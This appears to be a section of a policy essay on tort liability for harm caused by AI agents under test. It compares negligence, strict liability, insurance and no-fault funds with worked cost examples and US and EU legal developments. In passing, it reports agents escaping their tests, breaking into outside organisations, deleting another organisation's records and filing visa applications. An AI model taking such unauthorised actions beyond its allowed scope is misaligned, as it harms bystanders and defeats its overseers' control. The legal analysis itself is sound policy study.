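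Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). An employer generally pays when an employee wrongs somebody on the job, even if the employer was careful. Software is not an employee, so if its developer was careful, the victim may have nobody to sue.

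Weil's claim is tentative (he says "could"), and courts may still fill the gap. None of the organisations that the escaped agents entered appears to have sued by early December 2026, so no judge has had the chance to rule on the question.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law recognises. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show a failure of care, so the operator has to pay for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

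American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. An operator should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose, using invented dollar amounts, that a careless test run has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing $200,000 of harm to outsiders. Checking that the test is cut off from the internet costs $1 per run and lowers the chance to 1 in 23,500, roughly the rate of harmful runs that Anthropic first reported.

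Expected harm without care = $200,000 / 5,000 = $40

Expected harm with care = $200,000 / 23,500 ≈ $8.51

Spending $1 prevents about $31 of expected harm, so the check is part of due care. Suppose also that a run is worth $5 to the operator after it has paid for the check, or $6 without it:

| Operator's choice | Value to the operator | Expected harm to others | Operator's result under negligence | Operator's result under strict liability |
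|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Run without the check | $6 | $40 | −$34 | −$34 |
| Run with the check | $5 | $8.51 | **$5** | −$3.51 |

Both rules deter the careless run. Under negligence, the operator does the check and goes ahead, because it then owes nothing if harm follows. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $3.51 on each run, so it does not go ahead. Strict liability gives the better result here because each run earns $5 but causes $8.51 in expected harm. Over 100,000 runs under negligence, the operator would gain $500,000 and outsiders would lose about $851,000.

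The economist Steven Shavell argued in a 1980 paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, that liability for negligence can lead people to take the right amount of care each time they do something, but doesn't stop them from doing it too often. Courts look at how the defendant carried out the activity. They rarely ask whether the ten-thousandth run was worth doing, which would be hard to answer without knowing what each run was worth to the operator.

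Under strict liability, the more valuable runs still go ahead, so it doesn't amount to a ban. Suppose the first run is worth $20 to the operator and the value falls by $1 for every further 1,000 runs. Under negligence, the operator continues until a run is worth nothing, at 20,000 runs. Under strict liability, it stops after about 11,500 runs, when a run is worth only $8.51, the average harm a run causes other people. The last 8,500 runs would have earned the operator about $36,000 and cost other people about $72,000.

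This matters more for autonomous experiments than for most activities because software can repeat a trial so easily. A careful surgeon can do only a few operations a day, but an agent can run thousands of careful trials, each with a small risk that nobody can remove. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

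American courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The usual test is whether the activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Operating an experimental robot near a school might meet that test, but a hacking exercise probably would not unless the agent reached something like a hospital or a power station.

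Shavell also identified a weakness in strict liability. If the operator pays for everything, the victim has less reason to be careful. A company that left its systems unprotected could recover all its losses from the operator of an AI agent that broke in. Courts can mostly solve this problem by reducing a careless victim's award. The problem is also smaller when the victims are strangers, who can do little about a test they have never heard of.

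### The American dispute in autumn 2026

The Trump administration holds that existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also prefers existing liability laws to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible at all, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

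Bessent's principle sounds like strict liability, which the law he wants to rely on mostly does not impose. The $5 run would probably go ahead under current law, but it would not if creators were liable for whatever they build.

After Anthropic reported that a model under test had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the organisations affected and to any Americans harmed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the statement in full. The task force called the process "not optional", but it did not say what would happen to a company that refused, and a press statement does not give victims the right to sue.

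Later steps have relied more on encouragement:

- In mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents, and three federal agencies then published voluntary practices, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.
- In November, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report incidents and weaknesses in good faith, as Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports.
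- A White House memo dated 7 December tells agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging such reports and proposing ways to ease the liability they can bring. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, notes that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

The memo is mainly for companies that face cyberattacks, such as Hugging Face, and it makes sense for them. Extending the same protection to a developer whose own agent did the hacking would be a mistake if the protection covered the victim's losses as well as government fines. Forgiving a fine encourages honesty at the public's expense, but forgiving compensation would make the victim pay for that encouragement.

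Several members of Congress want new liability laws. At the start of October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is close to a negligence standard and would fill much of the gap that Weil describes, but a developer that set reasonable limits could still run as many tests as it liked.

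Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so this is the proposal that would make an operator reconsider the $5 run.

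An older bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists the Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who could sue, but does not list companies that an agent has broken into.

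None of the three had become law by early December 2026. The stricter ones will be hard to pass because the White House prefers existing law.

The developer may also share fault with another company. Meta blamed its outside tester, Irregular, for a break-in, and a victim could wait years for two companies to resolve such a dispute. A Future of Life Institute model bill for American states addresses this through joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from any responsible company and leaves the companies to divide the cost afterwards. This is hard on a small firm that made a small mistake, but otherwise the victim would have to wait while the companies settled how much each one owed.

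### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts still struggle with whether software counts as one. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

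A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely true.

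Whether this reaches a system still under test depends on where the test takes place. A company escapes liability if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. Three situations give different answers:

- **A test inside the company.** The directive probably doesn't apply, even if the agent escapes, because the company never supplied the system and did not mean to use it outside the test.
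- **A trial in public before a product goes on sale.** The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A delivery robot on a real street, carrying real parcels, could fit that definition. A prototype that only gathers data is less certain, and courts will have to decide.
- **A product on sale that keeps experimenting on its customers.** The directive applies, and the manufacturer stays responsible for defects that come from updates under its control.

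Under the EU AI Act, companies that test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions are liable for the damage they cause only where other European or national law makes them liable, so the Act doesn't fill gaps in those laws.

The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of private data. It would not cover Hugging Face's clean-up costs, the loss of the records that an Anthropic model deleted from another organisation, or the copying of private data that an agent left intact. People whose data was copied may have a separate claim under privacy law.

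A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. This is an odd rule for experiments, which are often run because nobody knows what will happen. The defence makes the injured person bear the cost of that ignorance.

The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over AI under ordinary negligence rules, but dropped it in 2025. For most break-ins, European victims therefore depend on their own country's law.

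### What liability cannot do

Even strict liability works only if the victim notices the harm. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not. If p is the chance that a victim finds out and makes a claim, then:

Expected payment per run = p × $8.51

The operator goes ahead with the $5 run whenever p is below about 59%. If only one victim in three would find out, the expected payment is $2.84, so strict liability no longer stops the run.

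One answer is to divide the damages by p, so that an operator caught one time in three pays $600,000 instead of $200,000. This restores the right incentive in theory, but it would triple the bill for an operator that finds its own mistake and reports it. The higher figure should apply only when the operator hid the harm or did not look for it.

The other answer is a duty to report incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, and that existing reporting rules did not reliably reveal them. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their state's threshold, and Fischer and Presta think no break-out so far has clearly met it. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline from 15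 days to 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition, so the change will do little for incidents that fall outside it. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia that an agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

Claimants must also prove causation, which in civil courts normally means showing that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the trial group had 6,000 failures, of which the trial caused 1,000. The chance that the trial caused any given failure is therefore only one in six. All 6,000 claims would fail, and the operator would pay nothing, even though nobody disputes that the trial caused 1,000 of the failures.

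Courts could instead award each person a share of their loss in proportion to the probability that the operator caused it. If a failure costs $600, each of the 6,000 people would get $100, and the operator would pay $600,000, which equals the harm it did. The 1,000 real victims would get too little, and the other 5,000 would be paid for failures the operator didn't cause. But the operator would have a reason to care about the result. Courts have accepted versions of this mainly in special cases, such as those involving drugs and asbestos.

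An operator may also be unable to pay. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A start-up with $50,000 can lose no more than $50,000, however much harm it does, so its expected payment is:

$50,000 / 23,500 ≈ $2.13

Under strict liability, the start-up would still make the $5 run, as would any operator with less than $117,500. OpenAI could easily pay $200,000, but even the largest company could not pay for an engineered epidemic or a long failure of the power grid. Strict liability would therefore give every developer too little reason to avoid disasters of that size, just as it gives the start-up with $50,000 too little reason to avoid the run.

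*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never occurred, and two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

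When a trial kills someone, a payment can replace the lost income for the family, but it does nothing for the person who died. Courts often base the award on what the survivors have lost, so killing someone with a low income and no dependants may cost the operator little. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they assess safety rules, and many awards and settlements are far lower. A rich company could treat such sums as a normal expense. Compensation should therefore supplement the ban on potentially fatal trials, and a promise to pay should not exempt any operator from that ban.

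### Insurance, shared funds and no-fault payments

Compulsory insurance covers harm caused by operators that cannot pay for it themselves. The start-up would have to buy cover for the full $200,000 before running any tests, and if the insurer added 20% for its own costs and profit, the premium would be about $10.21 per run. The start-up would then face the same choice as a rich operator. An insurer also has a reason to inspect the test network beforehand and to refuse cover if it is still connected to the internet.

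Under a 2018 British law, when an insured car that the government has listed as self-driving causes a crash, the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether to blame the software, the sensors or the owner.

Insurers may not want to cover these risks. They set prices from past claims, and there are few. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims in one week, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A government that made cover compulsory without checking that insurers would sell it could unintentionally ban the activity.

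The United States met a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the money for an accident now comes in layers:

1. The owner of each large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress decides what else to do.

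For the most serious accidents, the companies also give up the defence that they were not at fault. An AI version might require 20 developers to carry $500 million of insurance each and to promise to pay another $100 million each if a disaster occurs. If one developer caused a disaster and went bankrupt, its victims would still have $2.4 billion available from its insurance and the other 19 developers' payments. The developers would also have a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for the others' mistakes.

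The limit on liability is the most controversial part. Critics call it a subsidy, because the public bears any accident costs above $16 billion. Congress accepted a limit in 1957 because it wanted nuclear power stations and private companies would not build them otherwise. AI companies are building without such a limit, so a government could copy the shared fund and leave out the limit.

No-fault compensation is better suited to small and medium harms. The injured person has to show that the trial caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless, and a fund pays from a fixed scale. Some medical research works this way. British drug industry guidelines call on companies to compensate people injured by a trial drug regardless of fault, and EU law requires each member state to have a system for compensating people injured by a drug trial. American rules are weaker, because researchers must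 tell subjects in riskier studies whether compensation is available, but no one has to provide it.

These schemes were designed for research subjects, who signed a consent form. The case for compensating bystanders is stronger, because they agreed to nothing and get none of the benefits that subjects sometimes get. A scheme for autonomous trials should cover anyone the trial harms, including companies, and pay for clean-up.

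A charge on each test run could finance a compensation fund, with higher rates for agents that could reach many people outside the test. The American scheme for vaccine injuries is funded in a similar way, by a charge of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents.

### Cost, deterred research and moral hazard

All of these schemes cost money to run, and legal fees can take up much of a small claim. But administration is the only extra cost, because the $8.51 of expected harm exists under every rule, including the present one, under which strangers bear it. A fixed scale of payments keeps the administrative cost low. A stronger objection is the burden on small operators, since a university laboratory might have to buy insurance that a large company could do without. Basing premiums on what a system can reach would help, because a test on a computer with no network connection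 should cost very little to insure.

The objection about deterred research is more serious, because the public also benefits from what hacking tests reveal. Suppose each run is worth $5 to the operator and another $10 to everyone else. The run is worth making, because its total benefit of $15 exceeds its cost of $8.51. Under strict liability the operator would still refuse, because it pays for all the harm but receives only a third of the benefit.

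The best response is to pay for the benefit directly. A public grant of $4 per run would persuade the operator to go ahead, and taxpayers would be paying for something they wanted. Waiving the operator's liability would also get the test done, but it would be a poor way to fund safety research, because whichever company the agent happened to attack would bear the cost.

Strict liability may also improve the research. Suppose an engineer finds a way to isolate the test, which adds $2 to the cost of each run and cuts the expected harm to $1. The run is now worth $5 − $2 − $1 = $2, and a strictly liable operator will adopt the method at once. An operator liable only for negligence may wait until courts know about the method and start to expect its use.

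Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. An operator with full insurance might stop checking its network. To discourage this, insurers usually make the customer pay the first part of any claim, raise the premium after an accident, and refuse to cover customers who break the rules.

These measures can leave another form of moral hazard in place. If an operator pays a flat annual premium or levy, an extra run adds nothing to its bill. As under negligence, the operator then takes proper care but runs too many tests. To prevent this, the charge has to rise with the number of runs, as some car insurance premiums rise with the number of miles driven.

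Strict liability with compulsory insurance, with premiums charged for each run, seems the best combination for most trials that can hurt strangers. A no-fault fund would also help victims whose claims are too small to take to court. A negligence rule is enough where the remaining risk is tiny or where the people exposed are customers who can leave.

### One harm under each scheme

Suppose an agent under test breaks into a small company, which spends $200,000 cleaning up. The operator had taken due care, and the victim noticed the break-in and can prove who caused it. The insurance policy makes the operator pay the first $10,000 and adds 20% to the expected cost of the rest. The no-fault fund pays three-quarters of the loss. The last column shows the operator's expected cost per run and whether an operator that gains $5 from each run would have made this one.

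| Scheme | Victim bears | Operator pays | Others pay | Would the run go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | Yes ($0) |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, if the developer had set reasonable limits | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | Yes ($0) |
| EU Product Liability Directive, which excludes claims by companies | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | Yes ($0) |
| Strict liability, as in Trahan's draft | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | No ($8.51) |
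| Strict liability, but the operator has only $50,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 | Yes ($2.13) |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance, priced per run | $0 | $10,000 | Insurer: $190,000 | No ($10.13) |
| The same, with a shared fund for disasters | $0 | $10,000 | Insurer: $190,000; fund: $0, because the insurance is enough | No ($10.13, before any payment towards other operators' disasters) |
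| No-fault fund, with a levy on each run | $50,000 | Only the levy | Fund: $150,000 | No ($6.38) |
| No-fault fund, with a flat yearly levy | $50,000 | Only the levy | Fund: $150,000 | Yes ($0 for an extra run) |
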